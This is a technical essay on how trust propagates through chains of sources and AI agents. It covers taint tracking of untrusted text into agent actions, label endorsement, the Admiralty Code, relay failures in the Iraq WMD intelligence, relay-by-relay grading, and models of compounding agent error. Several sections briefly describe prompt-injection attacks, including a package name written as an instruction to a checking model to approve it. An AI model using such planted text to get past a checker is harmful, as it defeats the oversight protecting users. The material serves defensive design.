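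In the pump example, the method would drop the forum post, get the same "yes" from the datasheet and allow the order. If the post had reported that a pump cracked at 90 °C and the model had answered "no", the datasheet alone would have predicted that answer poorly, and the label would probably have stayed untrusted. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a designer who knows in advance that the answer has to be trusted can skip the procedure and retrieve only trusted documents.

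### Tracking influence through paraphrase

An auditor can also examine the finished run to try to work out what influenced what. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint to do this from an agent's logs. It adds a unique code to text from untrusted sources and looks for the code in later tool calls. It also looks for shared wording, then for similar meaning, comparing whole documents first and then short passages. If it finds no trace, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call had the source contained something neutral. It saves its records between sessions, so it can follow a claim that an agent stored in one session and used in a later one.

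Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline modelled on FIDES detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms, because it treated a path from an untrusted source to an action as strong evidence that content had traveled along that path.

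The false alarms are a fair measure of over-labelling, but the baseline's 92 misses are less informative about the minimum rule. Forty of those misses come from four frameworks in which the baseline never raised an alarm. A planner that really marked everything after an untrusted item would not have missed cases within a single session, although it could lose the label between sessions.

NeuroTaint's errors show the limits of this approach. In ten of its 13 misses, the content no longer closely resembled the source, mostly because it had been repeatedly paraphrased or stored in memory. Most of its false alarms came from outputs that were on the same topic as an untrusted source, or that the model could have produced from what it already knew. The pump summary has the same problem. The datasheet and the forum post both mention 90 °C, so comparing their meaning with the summary cannot show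 which one supplied the figure. NeuroTaint also analyzes the run only after it ends, when the agent has already placed the order.

### Endorsement

These repairs are all meant to avoid giving an item an unnecessarily low label. But sometimes the agent has to use an untrusted source because no other is available. Endorsement is a deliberate decision to raise an item's integrity label after a check.

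*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a Python package that prints colored text. The agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post and needs to treat it as trusted before installing anything. The paper requires a check that an attacker can cause to fail but cannot use to get a chosen value through. Asking a second language model whether this is the right package doesn't meet that requirement, because an attacker can choose a package name that is itself an instruction to the second model to approve it. The user's request also has to be specific enough to determine what the system should check.

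An endorsement can also be limited to one field of one action, as in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), where trusted code can approve a value for that field alone. The agent may use a file path from an error log to select which file to edit, but it cannot use the log to choose the tool or authorize the edit. In 400 coding runs, the system safely completed 231 tasks, and no unauthorized value got past the checks. Santos-Grueiro treats the quality of the work separately, since an authorized edit can still be wrong.

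Garby and colleagues made endorsement an explicit command in a programming language for agents, so a reviewer can find every place where a program raises an integrity label. They proved that raising a label this way does not weaken the protection of secrets. Their agent, which always ran with its checks on, completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Garby and colleagues' agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

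The value of an endorsement as evidence depends on the check behind it. A designer could endorse the temperature in the forum post if it matches the manufacturer's database. The database would then support the claim by itself, and the forum post would add nothing. Costa and colleagues mention a weaker check, which raises a document's label if a filter finds no planted instructions in it. An honest forum post would pass this filter even if its author had misread the thermometer.

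### Long chains and agreeing sources

The minimum rule, like any scheme that grades a claim by its weakest link, does not account for repeated losses, because the minimum of 0.90 and 0.90 is 0.90. If a claim passes through ten summarizers that each preserve it nine times in ten, the rule gives it 0.90, the same as after one. If the summarizers err independently, the chance that all ten preserved the claim is 0.35. Integrity labels have the same weakness, since the claim stays trusted after any number of trusted summarizers, even if the last one drops the phrase "for brief periods".

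*Agent-Sentry* (2026) separately counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. This restores some information about the chain's length, but a series of trusted summarizers still counts as zero.

The rule also doesn't raise trust when sources agree. This is right for a hundred copies of one forum post, but it means that matching posts from a hundred owners who each tested their own pump are trusted no more than a single post.

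## Letter grades for sources and relays: intelligence practice and weakest-link grading

The integrity label "untrusted" covers both a forum user who has repaired pumps for thirty years and one who is guessing. Intelligence officers need finer distinctions, because most of their informants are outsiders. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a grading system that officers now call the Admiralty Code. NATO and other organizations still use it.

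### The Admiralty Code

An officer gives each incoming report a letter for its source and a number for its content.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
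| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record. The number depends on how well the report fits with everything else the officer knows, especially whether an independent source confirms it. Officers are supposed to choose the two separately. An informant with an excellent record can pass on something improbable (A5), and a habitual liar can report something that other sources confirm (E1).

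F and 6, the last grades on their scales, mean that the officer has no basis for a judgment. A new informant gets an F, and a report unlike anything seen before gets a 6. Software that converted the letters into scores, from 6 for A down to 1 for F, would therefore rank a new informant below one known to be unreliable. In the pump example, a forum user with no earlier posts gets an F, while one whose last ten posts about pumps were wrong gets an E.

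### Why letters allow a minimum but not a product

The letters A to E form an ordinal scale, so the code doesn't specify whether the drop from B to C is larger than the drop from C to D. Taking a minimum requires only the order of the letters, but multiplying or averaging requires numbers, and people choose very different numbers for the same letter.

In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains who were finishing a course for intelligence officers to estimate the probability that a report was true given only the grade of its source. Their average estimates were 0.86 for A, 0.73 for B, 0.57 for C, 0.36 for D and 0.18 for E. Individual estimates for C, "fairly reliable", ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The captains agreed much more on order. When they assigned probabilities to all 25 combinations of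 source grades A to E and accuracy grades 1 to 5, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89.

Differences of this size can reverse a comparison. Suppose one report comes from an A source through a D relay, and another from a C source through a C relay. Two officers agree that A means 0.90 and D means 0.40, but one takes C to mean 0.50 and the other 0.80.

| Rule | Value of C | A source, D relay | C source, C relay |
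|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Product | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | Either | D | C |

The two officers gave every source and relay the same letter, but they disagree about which report deserves more trust when they multiply or average the grades. They agree when they use the lowest grade, because both rank C above D.

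Taking the minimum still requires some conventions. F has no place in the order, so a designer must decide separately what to do with a chain that contains an F. A D must also mean the same thing for a relay as for a source. The two-part codes aren't fully ordered. Neither A3 nor C1 ranks above the other, because A3 has the better source and C1 the better content. Taking the minimum on each scale gives C3, which is worse than either report, just as combining Siddiqui and colleagues' labels for trust and date can produce a label worse than both inputs.

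### How officers use the two scales

In practice the letter and the number tend to match. Samet cites an Army field exercise in which fewer than half of the reports carried both ratings. Among those that did, 87% had a matching pair (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). A1 and B2 together accounted for 80%, and B2 for 74%.

This is partly reasonable because, as Samet points out, an officer who knows nothing else about a report can only estimate its truth from its source's record. But a 2 inferred from a B adds no information, so a composition rule that used the letter and the number as separate evidence would count the source's record twice.

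Most of the captains expected ratings on the two scales to match. Samet gave them a rating on one scale and asked how probable each rating on the other was. Ten answered as though the two ratings were independent, which is what the Army's instructions implied. The other 27 thought a matching rating was most likely. At the end, 24 of the 37 said they could not really make the two judgments independently.

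The captains also compared 100 pairs of reports. In each pair, one report predicted an attack on camp X and the other an attack on camp Y, and one had the better letter while the other had the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. Their probability estimates also gave more weight to the number. A drop of two letters lowered the estimate about as much as a drop of one number. They gave E1 an average probability of 0.75 and A5 only 0.38.

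A captain who chose an A3 report over a C1 report in one task should have given A3 the higher probability in the other. In about a third of cases, the answers were either ambiguous (both codes got the same probability) or inconsistent (the rejected code got the higher probability). The vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least once. Yet their answers changed little when they repeated the same task, so the form of the question seems to have affected their answers more than the passage of time did.

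In more recent experiments, 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and the UK, and then 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States, saw codes with no report attached. They rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with each code would be and how likely they would be to use it. They answered most questions twice.

The researchers expected people to answer less consistently when the letter and number conflicted. Earlier work with small groups of analysts had found this, but its scoring method favored extreme answers, which people tend to give for matching codes such as A1. With a different method, the analysts were most consistent on moderately mixed codes such as A3 and least consistent on matching ones. Members of the public were also most consistent on moderately mixed codes, although only the difference from strongly mixed codes such as A5 was statistically significant.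 Some comparisons that controlled for extreme answers still slightly supported the researchers' expectation, so the question remains open.

The wording of the question also affected the ratings. When participants judged accuracy, the letter and the number had roughly equal influence, except that analysts considered E1 more likely to be accurate than A5. When they judged trustworthiness, the letter had more influence. Analysts rated the report with the better source as more trustworthy in all three comparisons, and the public did so in two. If a company asks its reviewers how "trustworthy" a summary is, they may therefore judge the website behind it.

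Samet's captains gave the number much more weight than these participants did, possibly because Samet asked about a specific attack, while the recent experiments used bare codes. The analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers, although 62% of the analysts already knew the scales, compared with 13% of the public.

Samet recommended replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on all available information, and keeping a separate record of each source's performance. Those probabilities could be multiplied, but they would have to match how often reports turned out to be true, and Samet expected it to be very hard to get officers to assign probabilities that did.

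### A report that passes through several people

The Admiralty Code grades the source with a single letter. Suppose an informant repeats something a cousin said, and a foreign intelligence service translates the conversation and sends on a summary. The letter could describe the cousin, the informant or the foreign service. The code has no separate grade for a relay and no rule for combining several grades. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) instead attaches comments about the reliability of the informant and any "sub-sources", the people the informant is quoting.

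After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, official inquiries in Britain and the United States examined why intelligence services had wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (Butler, 2004), which sets out the British inquiry's findings, lists questions that an intelligence service must answer before considering what a report claims. The first is "Has the informant been properly quoted, all the way along the chain?"

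A good grade for an informant can hide an unreliable source behind them. One of the two informants who supplied most of SIS's reports on these weapons in 2002 had an established record, and other evidence had confirmed this person's reports on other subjects. SIS therefore issued reports in which the informant quoted a new sub-source, though it added a caution about the sub-source's links to opposition groups. After the war, SIS came to seriously doubt what the sub-source had supplied. An A or B for the informant could have been correct and still have led readers to give the reports too much weight. In another case, SIS withdrew two reports, and the supposed source denied ever having provided the information.

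A relay can also change a claim, making it wrong even if the source is truthful. SIS received most of its information about mobile biological laboratories from a source it could reach only through a foreign service. When SIS officers questioned the source after the war, they learned that the relayed reports had left out significant details. They concluded that the laboratories would have produced a liquid slurry, which would not last as long as dried agent, so they were unsuitable for building up a stockpile. Butler concluded that accurate reporting from this source would not have supported the judgment that Iraq had recently produced stocks.

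Other changes came later, in the government's public dossier of September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for British ministers, had warned that some of its judgments rested on limited intelligence, but the dossier did not make those warnings clear enough. It also left out that certain aluminum tubes would need substantial re-engineering before Iraq could use them to enrich uranium. Butler found that this omission strengthened the impression of a nuclear program. A summarizer makes the same kind of error when it shortens "90 °C for brief periods" to "90 °C".

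### Curveball

The American inquiry found a more complete failure to check a source. According to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the claim that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons came mainly from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, refused to give the Americans direct access to him, and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the US Defense Intelligence Agency that gathers information from people. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT distributed almost 100 of Curveball's reports.

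Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether Curveball was truthful. Its officials told the Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that validating the source was the analysts' job. The analysts found the reports detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already knew. But analysts can establish only whether a story makes sense. The Commission wrote that the people handling a source also have to check whether he had the access he claims, what his motives are and whether a hostile government controls him. The analysts treated evidence that the information was credible, which the Admiralty Code grades with a number, as evidence that the source was reliable, which it grades with a letter.

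The wording became firmer as the claim moved from one document to the next. A December 2000 report referred to "credible reporting from a single source" and cautioned that the agencies could not confirm production. In October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. In September 2002, the CIA's director told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint assessment of the US agencies, stated that Iraq "has" biological weapons. Other evidence contributed, including old stockpiles that Iraq had not fully accounted for, but the agencies still relied mainly on Curveball for the claim about mobile factories. The CIA formally declared his reporting a fabrication in May 2004.

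Three other people had seemed to confirm the story, with one report each. One withdrew the story in October 2003. Defense HUMINT had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to recall that person's report, and analysts began using it again two months later. With a provenance polynomial, an agency could set a discredited source's symbol to 0 and recompute everything that used the source, but only if later documents still carried the symbol.

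### Circular reporting

Circular reporting occurs when a claim from one source comes back through a different channel and looks like independent confirmation. The WMD Commission explains that several intelligence services may rely on the same informant without knowing it. If they exchange reports but conceal their sources, each can mistake the others' reports for additional evidence. The Commission says this extensive sharing is one reason Western services seemed to agree about the threat from Iraq.

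The problem also arose inside the United States, where analysts usually couldn't tell from a series of CIA reports whether several people had said the same thing or one person had said it several times. A second foreign service also received Curveball's reports. In April 2002 that service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behavior was typical of fabricators, yet both foreign services continued officially to support the reporting, so two services were endorsing the claims of one informant.

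An agent can create the same loop by itself. Suppose the assistant reads the forum post about the pump and stores "tolerates 90 °C" in a company wiki. A month later, another agent finds both the wiki page and the post and counts them as two sources. On the Admiralty Code's scale, the claim might rise from 2 to 1, "confirmed by other sources". A good grade for every relay wouldn't prevent this, because every component may have copied the claim correctly. To avoid the error, the second agent would have to trace the wiki page back to the post.

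### Grading every relay

*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) proposes a system that grades each relay. It is modeled on hadith scholarship, in which Muslim scholars assessed statements attributed to the Prophet Muhammad and passed down through a series of narrators. The scholars required a complete list of the narrators and graded each one's integrity and precision. They examined the content separately, since a statement with an excellent chain of narrators could still be defective.

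In Raja's version, a narrator is any website, scraper, language model or person that supplies or changes a claim. A registry grades each narrator as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected, separately for each subject area. A new version of a model starts without a grade, even if the previous version had a good one. Raja does not specify the formula for updating grades from past performance.

A chain normally receives the grade of its worst narrator. A chain with a gap in its record cannot rank above "weak", however good the recorded narrators are. In the MAP-Graph memory, by contrast, losing the record of a source can raise a claim's trust value.

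Raja makes an exception for models that write new text. An extractor can only lose or damage information, but a model that combines several documents may correct an earlier mistake from its own knowledge or replace a correct figure with a wrong one. Such a model can always lower the grade, but it can raise the grade only as far as its own, and only if other evidence supports the correction.

A separate program compares the claim with the knowledge already stored. The chain grade and the result of this comparison together determine what happens to the claim.

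| Chain | Content agrees | Content conflicts | Checker cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, all narrators reliable | Serve | Human review | Serve with a warning |
| Good: complete, at least one narrator acceptable or ungraded | Serve with a warning | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| Weak: a weak narrator or a gap | Hold until another chain supports it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
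| Fabricated: a rejected narrator | Reject | Reject | Reject |

This system resembles the Admiralty Code, except that the letter covers every relay. "Cannot decide" corresponds to a 6, and an ungraded narrator corresponds to an F. The system ranks chains with an ungraded narrator above chains with a known weak one.

If the pump's datasheet and the extractor are reliable but the summarizer was just updated, the chain is graded "good". The assistant could give the answer with a warning if stored knowledge supports it. If the checker cannot decide, a person has to review the claim first.

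### The physics test

Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from two sets of undergraduate physics textbooks. Raja assigned each claim to one of two PDF scrapers and one of two ingest steps, which prepare claims for storage, then damaged claims at a set rate for each component, for instance by swapping digits, reversing signs or deleting "not". The registry used 30% of the claims to work out its grades, and the rest were kept for testing. There were ten runs, each covering five subject areas, so each component could receive 50 grades.

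| Component | Share of claims it damaged, by design | Grade from the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Newer scraper | 1% | Reliable in all 50 cases |
| Better ingest step | 2% | Acceptable in all 50 |
| Weaker ingest step | 15% | Rejected in 49, weak in 1 |
| Older scraper | 18% | None |

The system quarantined every claim that had passed through a rejected component, 4,057 in all (29% of the test set), and logged the component responsible for each. This shows that the software followed its rule, but gives little evidence about whether the rule is good. The weaker ingest step left about 85% of its claims unharmed, so most of the quarantined claims were probably correct. Tracing each decision to one component is still useful because an engineer can see which one to replace.

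The registry recovered three of the four grades but missed the one for the worst component, the older scraper. Raja explains that this scraper was too rare in the calibration data to receive a grade in any subject area. Grading by subject makes such gaps more likely because it divides the evidence into smaller groups. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with the set-up, in which each claim went to one of the two scrapers with equal probability. The older scraper should have handled about half of the claims, and Raja reports that it was among the largest sources of damage. The shortage may have been in the claims the registry audited.

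The system treated its worst component, the ungraded scraper, better than it would have treated one graded as weak, so a complete chain that included the scraper could still count as "good". Raja recommends monitoring how much evidence supports each grade and treating a persistent shortage of evidence as a risk.

### Why the system served so few claims

Coverage here means the share of test claims that the system served, with or without a warning. It never exceeded 4.8% in the main comparison, even when Raja allowed reviewers to examine up to half of the claims. Coverage was low because the content checker only compared words and looked for negations. It caught obvious contradictions but returned "cannot decide" for most sentences from the textbooks. A "good" chain with that result has to wait for review, so the system could serve few of these claims without a human decision.

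A better grade for the chain would have avoided this, since a "sound" chain needs only a warning when the checker cannot decide. But if the registry graded the components as reported, no chain in the test could be "sound". Every chain included one of the two ingest steps, and the better one was graded only "acceptable", although it damaged just 2% of its claims. This strict grading made every usable chain depend on the checker.

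None of the claims that the system served were damaged. This is weak evidence for the grading, because the test used a simulated reviewer who never made a mistake. Raja also tried to compare the system with one that served claims according to a confidence score. Whether that system served as few as 20% of the claims or as many as 90%, 15% to 16% of those it served were damaged. The score did not help find the damage because it was fixed beforehand from features such as whether the text contained a formula. Raja therefore draws no conclusion about whether grading works better than a model's real confidence.

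Changing how readily the registry lowered a grade did not solve the problem. In a separate set of runs, a more lenient setting raised coverage from 7.1% to 10.0%, but the registry recovered no component grades, down from two.

A language model may be a better checker. In an earlier prototype, one found 19 conflicts in physics textbooks. People confirmed that all 19 were genuine, but in every case both statements were correct in their own setting. For example, momentum is mass times velocity for everyday objects, but a photon has momentum without mass. The model had found claims that needed a qualification, and a conflict between "90 °C" and "90 °C for brief periods" is of this kind. The prototype did not test whether the model could find false claims.

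### Corroboration between chains

Raja's system can raise the grade of a weak chain if an independent chain with at least a minimum grade supports the same claim. No amount of support can raise a claim above "sound". The software tests independence by checking whether the chains share a narrator, a model family or an original source.

The two physics collections had too few claims in common for this to affect the main test, so Raja tested it separately. The software raised the grade for all 603 pairs of matching sentences it evaluated from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, an edition in easier language, and for all 104 pairs from two physics textbooks. In eight further Wikipedia tests, it should have refused to raise the grade, for instance because the two chains used the same model family, and it refused every time.

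The perfect score on the 603 pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 65% of the pairs in a sample Raja inspected clearly stated the same fact. Simple English articles are also often simplified versions of the main ones, so some of the "independent" support may have been a paraphrase of the claim. The textbooks are a better test, since they have different authors and publishers, but Raja didn't test any textbook cases that the software should have refused. Two textbooks that repeated the same error from an older book would also pass the check if neither chain recorded that book as a source.

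## The product rule: multiplying the reliability of each step

In Raja's system, a claim that passes through ten "acceptable" narrators gets the same grade as a claim that passes through one. The product rule needs probabilities instead of letter grades, and it lowers the value at every imperfect step.

### Deriving the rule

Path A for the pump runs from the datasheet through the extractor to the summarizer. Out of 1,000 datasheets of this kind, 980 state the temperature limit correctly. The extractor converts 95% of those correctly, which leaves 931. The summarizer preserves the claim in 90% of these, which leaves about 838. The chance that the whole path is sound is therefore 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.838. The same calculation gives 0.513 for path B.

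This calculation uses the extractor's success rate on correct datasheets and the summarizer's success rate on correctly converted text. Multiplication is exact for any chain when each component's rate is measured on correct input like this. Designers usually have only an overall rate for each component, measured separately. They can multiply these overall rates if the components fail independently, meaning the summarizer fails equally often whether or not the extractor has failed.

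The product falls, as it should, when a step becomes less reliable or a designer adds another imperfect step. If the extractor garbles four tables in five, path A's reliability drops from 0.838 to 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.176. Adding a translator with a reliability of 0.95 and a second summarizer with 0.90 to the original path lowers the product to 0.716, while the minimum would stay at 0.90. The rule covers one chain at a time, so a designer needs another rule to count a second owner's post as support.

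### Bounds when failures overlap

Components often fail on the same items. Suppose a summarizer handles 90% of claims accurately, and its only fault is dropping phrases such as "for brief periods". Running it again on its own summary does no further damage, because those phrases are already gone. The chance that a claim is accurate after both passes is therefore still 0.90, but the product rule gives 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

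The product can also overestimate the chain's reliability. If the extractor fails only on scanned pages and the summarizer fails only on text from digital ones, no document has both failures, so the failures affect more documents than the product implies.

Even when nobody knows how the failures overlap, the separate reliabilities put limits on the answer. In path A, the components fail on 2%, 5% and 10% of items. In the worst case these are all different items, so 17% go wrong and 83% survive. In the best case, the summarizer would have damaged every item that the other two got wrong, so 90% survive. For n components with reliabilities r₁ to rₙ, the general statement is:

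max(0, r₁ + … + rₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all sound) ≤ min(r₁, …, rₙ)

Mathematicians call these the Fréchet bounds.

| Chain | Lower bound | Product | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.83 | 0.838 | 0.90 |
| Path B | 0.45 | 0.513 | 0.60 |
| Ten summarizers at 0.90 each | 0 | 0.349 | 0.90 |

The upper bound is the minimum rule, which is cautious for integrity labels but gives the most optimistic value consistent with the figures when applied to probabilities. A designer who wants a safe number and knows nothing about the overlap should use the lower bound. For ten summarizers that bound is zero, so the designer would have to test the whole chain to learn anything useful.

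### Claims that are true after a bad step

The product gives the chance that every component worked correctly, but an answer can be true even if one did not. How much this matters depends on how errors change the claim.

Take a yes-or-no claim and assume that every unsound step reverses it. A second error then restores the original answer. If the claim is true with probability p before a step of reliability r, it is true afterwards with probability rp + (1 − r)(1 − p). Each step multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 2r − 1, so after n steps the probability is:

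pₙ = 0.5 + (2r − 1)ⁿ × (p₀ − 0.5)

For a source with a reliability of 0.98 and five steps with a reliability of 0.90 each, this formula gives 0.5 + 0.8⁵ × 0.48 = 0.657. Multiplying the reliabilities gives 0.579, and the gap between the two results widens as the chain grows.

| Steps at 0.90 | Product | Probability true if errors reverse the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.657 |
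| 10 | 0.342 | 0.552 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.506 |

A low product, such as 0.119, means that the answer has little support, not that there is evidence against it. In this model, the answer is about 50% likely to be true, because the chain has destroyed almost all the information from the source.

When one step gets a number wrong, a later error rarely restores the correct value. If the temperature limit could take ten values and an error is equally likely to produce any of the nine others, the five-step chain has a reliability of 0.588, close to the product of the steps' reliabilities.

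Errors can also favor one answer, as when a summarizer drops qualifications and so turns "no" into "yes" but never the reverse. Suppose the source is always right, both answers are equally common, and each of five steps changes 10% of the "no" answers it receives to "yes". By the end, 41% of the correct "no" answers have become "yes". A final "yes" is then right 71% of the time and a final "no" is always right, a difference that a single reliability figure for each step cannot represent.

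### Subjective logic

*A Subjective Metric of Authentication* (Jøsang, 1998) proposed a calculus called subjective logic for deciding whether a public key belongs to its supposed owner. The calculus replaces a single probability with an "opinion" made of three numbers that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u).

Jøsang's *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Certification Chains* explains the difference with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, so the opinion that the next ball will be red is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, so the opinion is (0, 0, 1). Most people who had to bet would put the chance of red at 0.5 for both urns, even though they know much more about the first.

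Now suppose that A has an opinion (b_B, d_B, u_B) about B's recommendations, and B passes on an opinion (b_p, d_p, u_p) about a claim. A's resulting opinion about the claim is:

- belief = b_B × b_p
- disbelief = b_B × d_p
- uncertainty = d_B + u_B + b_B × u_p

A's belief in the claim is A's belief in B multiplied by B's belief in the claim, as in the product rule. A's distrust of B adds to A's uncertainty about the claim, because a bad recommendation leaves A uninformed and does not show that the claim is false. This differs from the model in which every error reverses the claim.

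Applied to the pump, with each step's failure rate entered as disbelief in that step, the formulas give these results:

| Path | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the datasheet | 0.838 | 0.017 | 0.145 |
| B, from the forum post | 0.513 | 0.342 | 0.145 |

The software accounts for the same loss of 0.145 on both paths. The rest of the difference comes from the forum post, which has a 40% chance of being wrong. The table shows that a better summarizer would not fix that.

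In Jøsang's own example, A trusts B as a recommender to the degree (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) and believes that the key B signs with really is B's to the degree (0.98, 0, 0.02). A needs both to hold, so Jøsang's "and" operator combines them into about (0.941, 0.020, 0.039). B then vouches for E's key with (0.98, 0, 0.02), and A's opinion of that key is (0.922, 0, 0.078). When E in turn vouches for G's key with (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), A's opinion of G's key is (0.821, 0.046, 0.133), with lower belief and higher uncertainty than for E's key.

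Subjective logic still requires independence. Jøsang notes that combining an opinion with itself using "and" is meaningless, and that "and" is ordinary multiplication when uncertainty is zero. The recommendation formula also assumes that recommenders behave the same way no matter who is asking.

The system must also pass the three numbers along with the claim. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes the problem that an agent may receive uncertain information from another agent and treat it as fact. If the summarizer writes only "The pump tolerates 90 °C", the next agent receives no estimate of uncertainty to pass on.

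### Do agent errors compound at a constant rate?

When one agent performs many similar steps, a designer might test a single step and raise its reliability to the power of the number of steps. This works if late steps fail as often as early ones.

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured the length of a task by how long a human needs to complete it. They then estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per human minute fitted these data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. This model applies the product rule to minutes instead of steps, so each agent has a half-life, and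 doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord pointed out that this would happen if a task consisted of many subtasks that all had to succeed and agents seldom recovered from mistakes.

A constant failure rate implies that the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But across models, Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six.

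Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ). The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, an agent's 99% horizon would be about 1/1,160 of its 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 under a constant rate. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher, so the data provide very little information about performance at high reliability.

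The apparent decline in the failure rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. If half of all tasks are so easy that every step succeeds, and steps in the other half succeed 80% of the time, the average step reliability is 0.90 at the start. Multiplying that over ten steps gives 0.35, but the true average success rate is 0.55 because the easy tasks all succeed. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no success curve of either METR's or Hamilton's form can rule out a failure rate that *rises* during each task.

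Zhao looked instead at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, doubling the task's length squares its chance of success, as does requiring two independent runs to succeed. So the success rate on tasks twice as long should match the rate at which two runs of the shorter tasks both succeed, even if some tasks are much harder than others. If the longer tasks succeed less often, the failure rate is rising as the task goes on.

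Zhao found no convincing sign of a falling failure rate for any model in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate for the five models with the longest horizons. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These interpretations assume that a long task is like a short one continued. If long tasks are harder per minute, the same pattern would appear even if the failure rate stayed constant during a task.

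Human time may also be a poor stand-in for the number of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, treats human time as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's strength in chess, and explains the data about as well without assuming a chain of subtasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, an agent that succeeds on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones.

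Controlled experiments can count steps directly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running total as words arrived. If every step succeeds with probability p and mistakes are never corrected, a model can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore increases the number of steps it can complete with 50% probability from 69 to 693.

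In practice, p did not stay constant. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted into the record of earlier turns, the lower the model's later accuracy was. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

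In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models on four artificial tasks. A constant failure rate per step fitted the results better than the two alternatives tested in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. On a task that required following a series of links with tool calls, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. A constant failure rate would predict 76% success with sixteen links, but the model succeeded 13% of the time.

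Mittal's projections for longer tasks are harder to use. Mittal reports an average step reliability of 0.61, which implies 2% success over eight steps, but projects 42%. This may be because Mittal projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results, in which case a few nearly perfect combinations would keep the average high.

A designer who tests short chains and uses the product rule to extrapolate to longer ones can therefore underestimate their reliability when tasks vary in difficulty, or overestimate it when errors cause more errors.

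### Long chains with checks and repairs

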